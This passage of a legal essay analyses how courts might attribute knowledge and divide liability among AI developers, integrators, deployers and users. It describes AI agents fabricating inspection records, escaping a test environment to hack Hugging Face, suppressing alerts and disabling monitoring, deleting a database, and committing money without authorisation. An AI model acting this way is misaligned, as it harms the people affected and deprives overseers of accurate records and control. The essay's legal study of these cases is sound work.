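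If *R* is a day instead of 20 minutes, the second landlord's score rises to 0.95, so that landlord also counts as knowing. An hour's search is a small effort when gas may be leaking, so the longer reference time is easier to defend. But a judge who chose it for that reason would still be deciding how hard the landlord should have looked, as courts already do in negligence cases, though the formula makes that judgment more explicit.

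In Perrier's simulation, whether a company "knows" something depends heavily on the reference time. Two imaginary companies searched the same 62 documents, and the threshold for knowledge was a score of 0.7. In the test of actual knowledge, both found the right answer. One took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83, while the other took 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, so only the faster company "knew". The scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds. A court is unlikely to accept that a company did not know something because its search took about four seconds longer.

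The simulation is more informative about errors. Perrier included documents that used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing. In two of the four tests, the slower company's keyword search missed documents it needed to find and scored zero. A regulator could fairly ask why a company with many euphemistic documents still relied on keywords.

The error formula also assumes that the three errors are independent, and Perrier recommends measuring them together when they are not. They probably would not be independent here, because if the landlord's search checked the log against the inspection register, it would be comparing two records made by the same AI agent, one of which was false.

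The proposal is most useful where it separates legal states of mind. A company has actual knowledge only if it ran the search. If it could have run a good search but did not, it has constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing what it should have found out. If it suspected the truth and deliberately avoided an easy, reliable search, it was wilfully blind. On this approach, an unread log is evidence that the landlord should have known about the gas report, which supports a negligence claim but is not usually enough for fraud.

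### A programmer's knowledge in Singapore

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked for a human state of mind behind a program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's platform off from outside market prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. The platform then closed some customers' positions by making them buy the cryptocurrency ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. That price came from a fallback of ten bitcoin per ether, which the programmer of B2C2's software, Maxime Boonen, had chosen for times when there were too few orders to set a normal price.

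Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 had been watching when the software made the trades.

The trial judge therefore looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. A majority of the Court of Appeal also focused on the programmer, but was willing to consider what he learned up to the time of the trades. It asked whether he had written the program knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake. He had not, so B2C2 won its contract claim. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing those trades. He believed such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

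The majority's approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as B2C2's did. Boonen had chosen the price himself, so it made sense to ask why he chose it. But nobody instructed the landlord's AI agent to invent inspections. The trial judge recognised that the law might have to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

It is also unclear whether the developer or the integrator would count as the programmer of the landlord's agent. Neither company's engineers knew about the boiler or worked for the landlord. Mance's question is easier to apply, because a court could ask what an honest caretaker would have realised on reading the gas report. But what a person in the agent's place would have known would not prove that the landlord was dishonest.

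### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and controlled the test environment involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. On 21 July, it announced that its AI agents had escaped from the environment, which was supposed to be isolated, and hacked into Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored.

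California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or seriously interferes with the community. Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls.

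No court has ruled on these claims, and the points in the complaint do not all have the same support.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July | OpenAI announced it |
| OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later | The state attributes this account to OpenAI |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state alleges that OpenAI admitted this to Bonta's office |
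| In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources | Allegation |
| OpenAI's assurances about safety misled customers and the public | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Allegation; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office |

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The size of the penalties would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. Eighty violations would cost a defendant only $200,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld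 about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants as violations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI says that since the attack it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

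The state attributes knowledge to OpenAI itself in the complaint's introduction, without identifying an employee who had that knowledge or asking the court to combine what several employees knew. It alleges that the company "is well aware" that its models behave unpredictably and "knew" that the models it tested were dangerous. The state can plead this way partly because the Unfair Competition Law does not generally require proof of knowledge or intent. A practice can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead the public, whatever the company believed.

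Knowledge may matter more to the nuisance claim. When California cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint, an appeals court in 2017 treated knowledge of the hazard as part of the claim that the companies had promoted the paint for use in homes, and let the plaintiffs prove it with circumstantial evidence. California could similarly rely on OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the state says go back nearly a decade, and would not need the collective knowledge doctrine.

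The allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs covers two different failures. If an employee saw the signs and ignored them, OpenAI may have been reckless. If everyone missed them, the state has evidence of poor monitoring but not of a guilty mind. It may be hard to prove which happened, because alerts do not always reach a person. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites METR's testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or try to restrain those models through prompts. According to Boone, the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

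The 80 losses of control help prove what OpenAI knew in July only if they happened before the attack and someone had noticed them by then. Later incidents may still justify an order to change its practices.

Pooling could become important if a victim sued for fraud or punitive damages. Suppose one employee had noticed unexplained internet traffic from the test environment, another knew of a weakness in its barriers, and a third knew that the agents lacked their usual safeguards. A court following *Bank of New England* might combine these facts and find that OpenAI knew its agents could escape. One following *Science Applications* would refuse to combine them, but could still ask whether the company had been reckless in failing to connect them. Each earlier escape would make recklessness easier to prove and reduce the victim's need for pooling. This fits Petrin's view that most AI harm stems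 from corporate failures such as poor testing or supervision.

If OpenAI's systems recorded the attack as it happened but no employee noticed until Hugging Face called, it is more accurate to say that OpenAI should have known about the attack than that it knew. Treating every log as knowledge would lead to the strange result that OpenAI knew from the first hour. California alleges something close to "should have known" when it criticises the company's monitoring.

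### Three facts in three companies

In the landlord example, people at three companies each knew one important fact: that the model tended to record unfinished work as done, that the confirmation step was missing, or that the boiler's service was overdue. If they had all worked for one company, a court willing to pool what they knew could have found that the company knew it was relying on an unreliable AI agent, which nobody was checking, to handle gas reports about a boiler overdue for service.

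The court cannot make that finding about three separate companies. An employee's knowledge counts as the employer's because the employee acts as its legal agent, and the developer's testers do not act for the landlord. If a court pooled the facts anyway, the combined knowledge would belong to the supply chain as a whole, which the tenant cannot sue. The policy argument for pooling is also weaker, because a company decides how its own staff share information, but the landlord had no say in what the developer's testers reported or to whom.

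In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under California's Unfair Competition Law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Even in a joint suit, the nonprofits have to show that each company broke the law, and what OpenAI knew about its agents does not automatically count as Google's knowledge.

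A company can have notice of facts known to another company that acts as its legal agent. Under the Restatement of Agency, this happens when the fact is material to the agent's duties to its principal. An integrator that only sells software is not the landlord's legal agent, but if it also runs the landlord's repairs desk and books engineers on the landlord's behalf, it may well be one. The landlord could then have notice that the confirmation step was off, as well as knowing about the boiler.

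This route has two limits that matter in AI supply chains. A principal is treated as knowing what its legal agent knows, but not the reverse, so the integrator would not be treated as knowing about the boiler merely because the landlord did. The Restatement also excludes facts that the legal agent owes someone else a duty to keep secret. If the developer had shared its test results with the integrator under a confidentiality agreement, the landlord would probably not have notice of them.

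Companies that share a common plan can be liable together even if no court adds up what they knew. If the developer and the integrator had agreed to hide the test results from customers, each could be liable for what the other did to carry out the agreement, provided it knew what it was agreeing to. An ordinary contract to supply a model is not such a plan, even if the supplier knows some customers will misuse the model. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that terrorists were among their users and failing to stop them. The Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong.

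A duty to report is probably the most useful route, because it gets the facts to people who can act on them. The integrator's contract could require the developer to disclose any test in which the model made false records, and the landlord's contract could require the integrator to pass that disclosure on. If the warnings arrived, the landlord would actually know all three facts, so no legal fiction would be needed. If a company failed to give a warning, the company it should have warned could sue for breach of contract. The tenant usually could not enforce these contracts, but could use them as evidence that the companies had recognised the danger.

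Legislation can create similar duties for companies that would not agree to them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits. In the United States, 15 states have demanded transparency from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Information given only to a regulator would not reach the landlord unless the regulator published it or passed it on.

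### The effect on testing and logging

Pooling facts from logs and test reports may discourage companies from keeping such records. The developer in the landlord example knew about the false records its model made because it had tested for them, while a competitor that skipped the tests would have had nothing to disclose in court. Boone reports that Bonta, in California's suit, already cites a study in which OpenAI itself found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer at another developer might advise against publishing such a study, or even against doing it. But withholding information is also risky, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of that too.

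Courts can respond to some of this with the rule on wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. A developer could meet this standard if it received several complaints about false records and then cancelled the test that would have confirmed them. Merely never thinking to test for false records would not be enough. Perrier would go further and treat releasing a high-stakes AI system without any validation as evidence of recklessness.

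Duties to investigate cover more companies, because a plaintiff does not have to prove that the company suspected anything. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that manufacturers had a duty to test their products. A developer under a similar duty could not avoid paying compensation by arguing that it had not investigated.

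Suppose a flaw would poison ten tenants and cause each a $2 million loss. A developer that should have tested for the flaw but didn't could owe $20 million. One that tested and fixed the flaw would owe nothing, because nobody would be hurt. One that found the flaw and ignored it could owe the same $20 million plus punitive damages. Testing therefore makes a developer worse off only if the developer doesn't act on the results.

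The objection is stronger when the results are hard to interpret. A developer might run 50,000 tests and get hundreds of odd results, most of them harmless. After an accident, the plaintiff's lawyer needs to find only one result that resembles what went wrong. If a court treated the developer as knowing the contents of every test record once its computers stored it, more testing would create more liability, even for a developer that reviewed the results conscientiously.

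The rules on dangerous consumer products offer a fairer approach. Companies must tell the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a serious product hazard. But the commission's regulations ordinarily allow up to five working days for the information to reach the responsible executive from an employee who can see its importance, and ten working days to investigate when its meaning is unclear. A court could treat AI logs similarly, attributing a fact to the company only after a reasonable monitoring system would have found it and someone would have had time to assess it. A carbon monoxide report closed without a visit should meet that test within hours, though an isolated odd result among 50,000 might never meet it.

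That approach still works only if the company kept a log. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. A landlord that deleted its AI agent's log after hearing from the tenant's lawyer would risk a penalty, but the rule does not require it to keep a log in the first place.

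## Dividing the loss among developer, integrator, deployer and user

If the tenant persuades a jury that the developer, the integrator and the landlord were all careless, the court still has to decide how much of the $2 million each pays. Most American states use comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each careless party a percentage of the responsibility. Suppose it assigns the developer 20%, the integrator 30% and the landlord 50%. The building manager needs no separate share, because the landlord is vicariously liable for him. The AI agent gets no share either, because software cannot be at fault, so the jury has to account for the agent's actions in the shares of the companies behind it.

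Jurors set these percentages by judgment, not by formula. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment (2000), they consider how each party created the risk, what it knew about it and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. Another jury could hear the same evidence and assign the landlord 30%. Jurors might also assign a percentage to a tenant who had ignored a carbon monoxide alarm, and that tenant would then recover less.

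### When the integrator cannot pay

Suppose the integrator is insolvent. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer pays $400,000, the landlord pays $1 million, and the tenant cannot recover the integrator's $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the whole $2 million from either the developer or the landlord.

A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others. If the landlord paid the tenant everything, it could recover at least the developer's $400,000. Many courts would also divide the insolvent integrator's share between the other two in proportion to their fault, so the landlord would bear five sevenths of the loss and the developer two sevenths. Indemnity, unlike contribution, shifts the whole payment to someone else. A company can have a right to indemnity under a contract, or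 under the general law if it was blameless and had to pay for another party's wrong.

| Rule | Developer bears | Landlord bears | Tenant recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only liability | $400,000 | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Joint and several liability, with the integrator's share divided by fault | About $571,000 | About $1,429,000 | $2 million |
| Several-only liability, with a nondelegable duty on the landlord that covers the integrator's work | $400,000 | $1.6 million | $2 million |

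Joint and several liability can be hard on a solvent defendant, since a developer that was 20% at fault might have to pay all the damages. But under the several-only rule, the tenant, who was not at fault, bears the $600,000 shortfall.

States have settled this conflict differently, and many mix the two rules. California's Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, made liability several-only for non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering. Liability for economic damages, such as medical bills and lost earnings, remains joint and several. The tenant would recover $1.4 million in California if the whole loss were non-economic. If $800,000 of it were economic, the tenant would lose 30% of the remaining $1.2 million and recover $1.64 million.

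### The owner's liability for the roofer

In *Srithong v. Total Investment Co.* (1994), a roofing company was repairing a small shopping centre in California when tar seeped through a restaurant's ceiling and fell on a man's arm. The jury found the roofer 95% at fault and the centre's owner 5%. The trial judge ordered the owner to pay only 5% of the non-economic damages, but an appeals court made it liable for the entire award. The California Court of Appeal explained the reasoning in *Dennis Koepnick v. Kashiwa Fudosan America* (2009). Proposition 51 divides liability according to fault, but an owner with a nondelegable duty is liable for the contractor's carelessness because it is the owner, so there is no fault to divide between them.

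Dennis Koepnick hurt his back when a lift in an office building shuddered and threw him off his feet. The jury awarded him about $1 million in economic damages and $4.25 million in non-economic damages. It put 75% of the fault on the building's owner and its property manager, and 25% on Otis, which maintained the lift and had already settled for $110,000. Because the owner's duty was nondelegable, the owner could not subtract Otis's 25% share of the non-economic damages, $1,062,500, from what it owed.

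The owner argued that it could not have done the work itself because a 2002 statute allowed only certified companies to repair lifts. The California Court of Appeal replied that the owner could have become certified. More importantly, the test was whether the owner would have been liable if it had done the work in the same way, not whether it had the right to do the work. A court would probably give a similar answer to a landlord who argued that it could never have built or repaired a language model.

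Under the Restatement on apportionment, a party that is vicariously liable for someone else's wrong is similarly liable for that person's whole share, even in a state that otherwise allows only several liability. American courts tend to classify nondelegable duty as vicarious liability, which makes it harder for them to judge an AI agent's own conduct but helps the tenant here.

A nondelegable duty also puts the integrator's unpaid share on the landlord alone, whereas joint and several liability may put part of it on the developer. Making the landlord bear it all is reasonable if the landlord chose the integrator and could have checked its finances. But the tenant must first show that the integrator was performing the landlord's duty. The integrator sold a product, unlike the roofer and Otis, who were working on the building. If a court treated the AI agent as equipment, the tenant in a several-only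 state would again be limited to $1.4 million.

### A Tesla driver and a dropped phone

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a jury divided responsibility between a maker and a user. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

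In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025), but the jury could still assign him a share. The jury assessed compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was roughly $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). McGee's share was about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay, and under Florida's several-only rule the plaintiffs could not collect it from Tesla. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

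The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. But an accident can have two causes, and the jury evidently thought a better system would have prevented this one despite McGee's recklessness.

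Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that such verdicts turn manufacturers into insurers against reckless customers and discourage new safety features. This objection is weak against the compensatory award, because Tesla does not have to pay McGee's 67% share, but stronger against the punitive damages, which are nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

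Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). One issue is how fault percentages affect punitive damages, which a Florida statute generally limits to three times the compensatory damages. A limit based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, which is more than the punitive award. A limit based only on Tesla's share would be about $128 million and would cut the punitive award by some $72 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general argues for the lower limit if the court upholds punitive damages at all. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that Tesla should owe no punitive damages, or at most an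 amount equal to its share of the compensatory damages.

The foundation also notes that the plaintiffs went to trial only on strict liability theories, so juries can divide responsibility by percentage even when plaintiffs don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A jury would probably give the user of an AI agent a smaller share than McGee's. McGee was driving and could have watched the road, whereas a building manager who asks an AI agent to clear a backlog is not expected to watch each step. The Miami jury also did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and an integrator, because Tesla filled both roles.

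A user who sues over their own loss is in a worse position than an injured outsider. Marquette University Law School observes that a driver with McGee's share of the blame would recover nothing in most states, because they bar plaintiffs who were mostly at fault. PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its database, could also recover nothing if a jury found it mostly at fault for leaving a powerful token where the agent could access it.

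### Who can rely on the contract

The companies in a supply chain can agree in advance who will bear a loss. In a disclaimer, a supplier denies making promises about how well the product works. A liability cap limits what the customer can recover from the supplier, and an indemnity clause requires one company to reimburse another for certain claims by outsiders.

In their 2025 standard terms for business customers, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied their models without general warranties and capped most liability at roughly the fees the customer had paid in the previous year. They promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but made no comparable promise for personal injury claims. Customers had to indemnify the companies for some claims arising from the customers' own data, products or misuse. Integrators often use similar caps and disclaimers in their contracts with deployers.

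Contracts can make the final division of the loss very different from the jury's. Suppose the integrator is solvent after all, the landlord pays it $12,000 a year, and their contract caps liability at one year's fees. The landlord pays the tenant $2 million and asks the integrator to contribute its $600,000 share. If the cap covers contribution claims, the landlord gets $12,000 and bears the other $588,000. The landlord has no contract with the developer, so it can ordinarily still claim the developer's $400,000. If the integrator had agreed to indemnify the developer for such claims, the developer could pass that $400,000 on to the integrator.

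None of these clauses reduces what the tenant can claim, because a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a man injured by a defective wheel sue the carmaker for negligence, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with the maker. The landlord does have a contract with the tenant, but California law voids any residential lease term that waives the landlord's duty to prevent personal injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using contract terms to limit their liability to an injured person.

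The clauses matter more when the customer is the victim. If PocketOS had accepted terms that capped Cursor's liability, it might recover very little of its own losses. A car rental business that had never agreed to those terms could sue for more than the cap, but it would still have to prove its claim and might face the limits on recovering purely financial loss.

### Two methods for dividing fault

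Yao proposes to divide fault by examining how the person and the AI agent worked together. The proposal starts from the law of concerted action, under which people who carry out a common plan, or knowingly give substantial help to someone else's wrong, can be liable together. Yao's idea is that courts already know how to examine joint work by asking who controlled it, who relied on whom and who departed from the agreed task. Yao does not claim that an AI agent is a partner in a plan.

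The method sorts each harmful step into one of three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, the person controls every step, and ordinary product liability applies. In collaboration, the person may follow the AI agent's advice, which Yao compares to relying on a consultant, or may set a goal and let the agent decide how to reach it, much as a hirer does with an independent contractor. In the second case, the person is not automatically liable for how the agent carries out the task, and the blame tends to fall on whoever gave the agent too much freedom. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao would release the user from liability for the agent's actions and hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

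Yao gives the example of a man who, according to a March 2026 *New York Times* report, asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao treats this as collaboration because sponsorship was a way of getting him to Davos, even though he had not authorised it. A company that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a confirmation step might therefore be liable.

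Yao gives courts four questions to answer from the AI agent's log. In the original landlord example, the answers would be roughly these:

| Question | Closing the gas report | Inventing the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Had a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to clear the backlog | Yes, to clear the backlog |
| Do the logged steps connect the goal to the act? | Yes, closing a report shortens the backlog | Probably, if the agent needed an inspection entry to close the report |
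| Did the agent have permission? | Yes | It could write to the register, but nobody had authorised false entries |
| Was the act high-risk and unconfirmed? | Yes, it affected the tenant's safety | Yes, it hid a possible danger |

Both acts look like collaboration. The building manager would not be liable merely for asking the agent to clear the backlog, and the case would focus on the missing confirmation step. A jury might raise the integrator's share above 30%. If the landlord had itself switched off the step after a clear warning, Yao would count that against the landlord.

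The answers do not give percentage shares of the loss, and a small change in the log could alter the result drastically. If no logged step connected the invented inspection to the backlog, that act would count as drift, and liability for it would move from the landlord to the developer. Yao bases this on the rule that an employer is not liable when an employee is acting on private business. But an AI agent has no private business, and the landlord still chose to put it in charge of gas reports. The contractor comparison would not protect the landlord either if the landlord owed the tenant a nondelegable duty. Yao acknowledges that the framework has not been tested against court outcomes.

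*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes mapping the whole chain of causes instead of a single interaction. Its operational agency graph connects developers, companies that adapt the model, deployers, users and the AI systems themselves. Three observable features of an AI system would serve as evidence about the people behind it: how it pursues goals as evidence of intent, how it predicts outcomes as evidence of foresight, and its safety design as evidence of the standard of care.

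In one example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material to write the report. The user can argue that the request was harmless, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. A graph could help a court find the choices that made the copying possible, such as a decision to let the agent create others without approval.

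In the landlord example, the safety design is the most useful of the three features, because it leads directly to the integrator's decision to switch off the confirmation step. Goal-directedness is weaker evidence, because an agent's persistence in clearing a backlog does not prove that anyone at the integrator or the landlord intended a false record. The graph suits longer supply chains better than Yao's method, but jurors would still have to judge how much each company's choices mattered.

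### When AI agents call other AI agents

Both methods depend on records, which may be missing when AI agents from different companies work together. Suppose the landlord's agent sends the gas report to a second company's scheduling agent. The scheduling agent asks a third company's agent whether the report is new. The third agent answers that the report is a duplicate, so the scheduling agent tells the landlord's agent to close it. The tenant knows only that nobody checked the boiler.

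Srinivasan argues that regulators should require a record of every handoff between AI agents, with four pieces of information. In this example, they would help a court as follows:

- Which agent acted: the third company's agent, not the landlord's, first called the report a duplicate.
- What instructions it received: the scheduling agent may have passed on the words "carbon monoxide" or only "boiler fault".
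- What output it produced: the answer may have been "duplicate" or "possible duplicate, please check".
- Which company built it: the tenant needs a defendant, and an agent's name alone may not identify one.

Yao would also preserve approvals and permissions, which would show whether a person should have confirmed the closure.

Some of the necessary technology exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published common formats for recording what AI agents do and which tools they use. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardize how agents connect to tools and to each other. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity a research priority. Srinivasan says that a legal requirement to use such tools is missing, and that without reliable identities even a complete log may not identify the responsible company.

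How much missing records hurt the tenant depends on the liability rule. In a several-only state, the tenant has to prove each company's carelessness to collect that company's share, and each company can blame the others or a company that is not in court. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect everything after proving one solvent company's carelessness and its part in the harm. That company then has to find the evidence for a contribution claim against the others. A nondelegable duty helps the tenant even more if it covers the work of all three companies, because the tenant can then show that one of them was careless without proving which one.

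California courts have also sometimes excused victims from identifying the wrongdoer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet from one gun hit him in the eye. The state's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. That rule fits badly if only one of the AI companies was careless. In a closer case, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the court required the doctors and nurses who had been responsible for him to explain what had happened. The tenant knows as little about the exchange between the agents as the unconscious patient knew about his operation. But the doctors and nurses in *Ybarra* were caring for the same patient, whereas the AI companies may never have heard of each other or the tenant.

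Yao would let a court treat missing logs as evidence of a defective design, or shift the burden of proof to the party that controlled the logging. Otherwise the company most likely to be sued could benefit from keeping poor records. Existing logs can cause disputes too. In October 2025, Electrek reports, the judge in *Benavides* sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Tesla had denied having certain crash data, but an outside expert retrieved it. In its motion that August, Tesla had pointed to an earlier ruling that it had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. If neither company has a record of a handoff, a court applying Yao's rule would also have to decide which one should have kept it. The landlord usually cannot add logging to software that another company runs.

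Legislators could instead decide in advance who pays when AI agents from several companies cause harm together. Srinivasan suggests, among other options, presuming that the company that built the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it can prove otherwise. That company may not have chosen the other agents, since its own agent may have selected them while carrying out the task, but it could have limited its agent to approved partners or required them to keep logs. In the landlord example, the presumption would probably apply to the integrator, so if the integrator were insolvent, the tenant would still have to find someone else to pay.

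## Strict liability for developers

The developer is often the richest company in an AI agent's supply chain. Making it pay whenever its model causes harm, even if the developer was careful, is therefore one way to protect the tenant from an insolvent integrator. Product liability does this only if the tenant can prove a defect. Courts could drop that requirement by extending the strict liability rule they apply to explosives, or legislators could drop it by statute, as two drafts published in 2026 would.

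### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

Blasting is the usual example of an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil explains that such activities are uncommon and can create large risks for others even when done carefully. He thinks the law should treat developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in much the same way. Renee Henson defended a similar position on catastrophic harms in a 2024 article that Ramakrishnan cites.

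The second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. A court weighs them together, and an activity can qualify without meeting all six.

| Factor | Argument for including advanced AI agents | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems | Most of their work, such as sorting repair reports, seldom injures anyone |
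| Harm likely to be great | An AI agent could disable infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon | Experts disagree about how likely this is |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Developers cannot reliably predict what their models will do | Approval steps and narrow permissions prevent many accidents |
| Not in common usage | Only a few companies train such models | Businesses of all kinds use AI agents |
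| Unsuitable for its location | A model on the internet is never far from possible victims | The factor suits blasting in a city better than software |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | The worst outcomes would be irreversible | AI agents do a great deal of useful work |

The third Restatement reduces the list to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

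"Everyone involved" includes deployers and users, which makes the condition about care hard to meet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. Judge Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He reasoned that the leak came from somebody's carelessness with the tank car, which negligence law could deal with. An AI developer could make the same argument about an accident that a confirmation step would have prevented. California's suit against OpenAI partly supports this argument, because the state blames the July attack on a flawed test environment and poor oversight, which implies that better precautions would have worked.

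Supporters of strict liability can reply that training a frontier model is not in common usage because hardly anyone does it, even though many people use AI agents. A comment in the third Restatement weakens this reply by treating electricity supply as common even where only one company provides it, because the wires are everywhere and most people are connected to them.

Developers can also argue from cases on dangerous products that strict liability for blasting falls on the blaster, not the factory that made the dynamite. In *Martin v. Harrington & Richardson* (1984), a federal appeals court refused to hold a handgun manufacturer strictly liable because the danger came from how people used the guns. A developer that sells access to a model resembles the manufacturer in these cases, and the deployer resembles the user. The comparison is less helpful to a developer that runs the AI agents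 itself, as OpenAI did in July.

Even if a court accepted the analogy with blasting, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), the noise of blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the blaster was not strictly liable, because blasting is abnormally dangerous for the debris it can throw and the ground it can shake, not for its noise. A court might similarly decide that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because it can attack computer networks, not because it can misfile repair reports. The outside company with the damaged computers would then have a stronger strict liability claim than the poisoned tenant.

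### Weil's case for changing the law

Weil's proposals respond to two shortcomings of current law, which his *Post series on “Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI”* summarises: victims generally have to prove negligence, and the law greatly restricts punitive damages. He thinks courts could correct both, but that legislators should consider acting first so that developers know in advance what they will owe. In October, Weil (2026) argued again in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law needs to change if AI companies are to answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

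The main argument for strict liability is that frontier developers take risks with other people's safety. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) says liability deals with this problem directly. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over.

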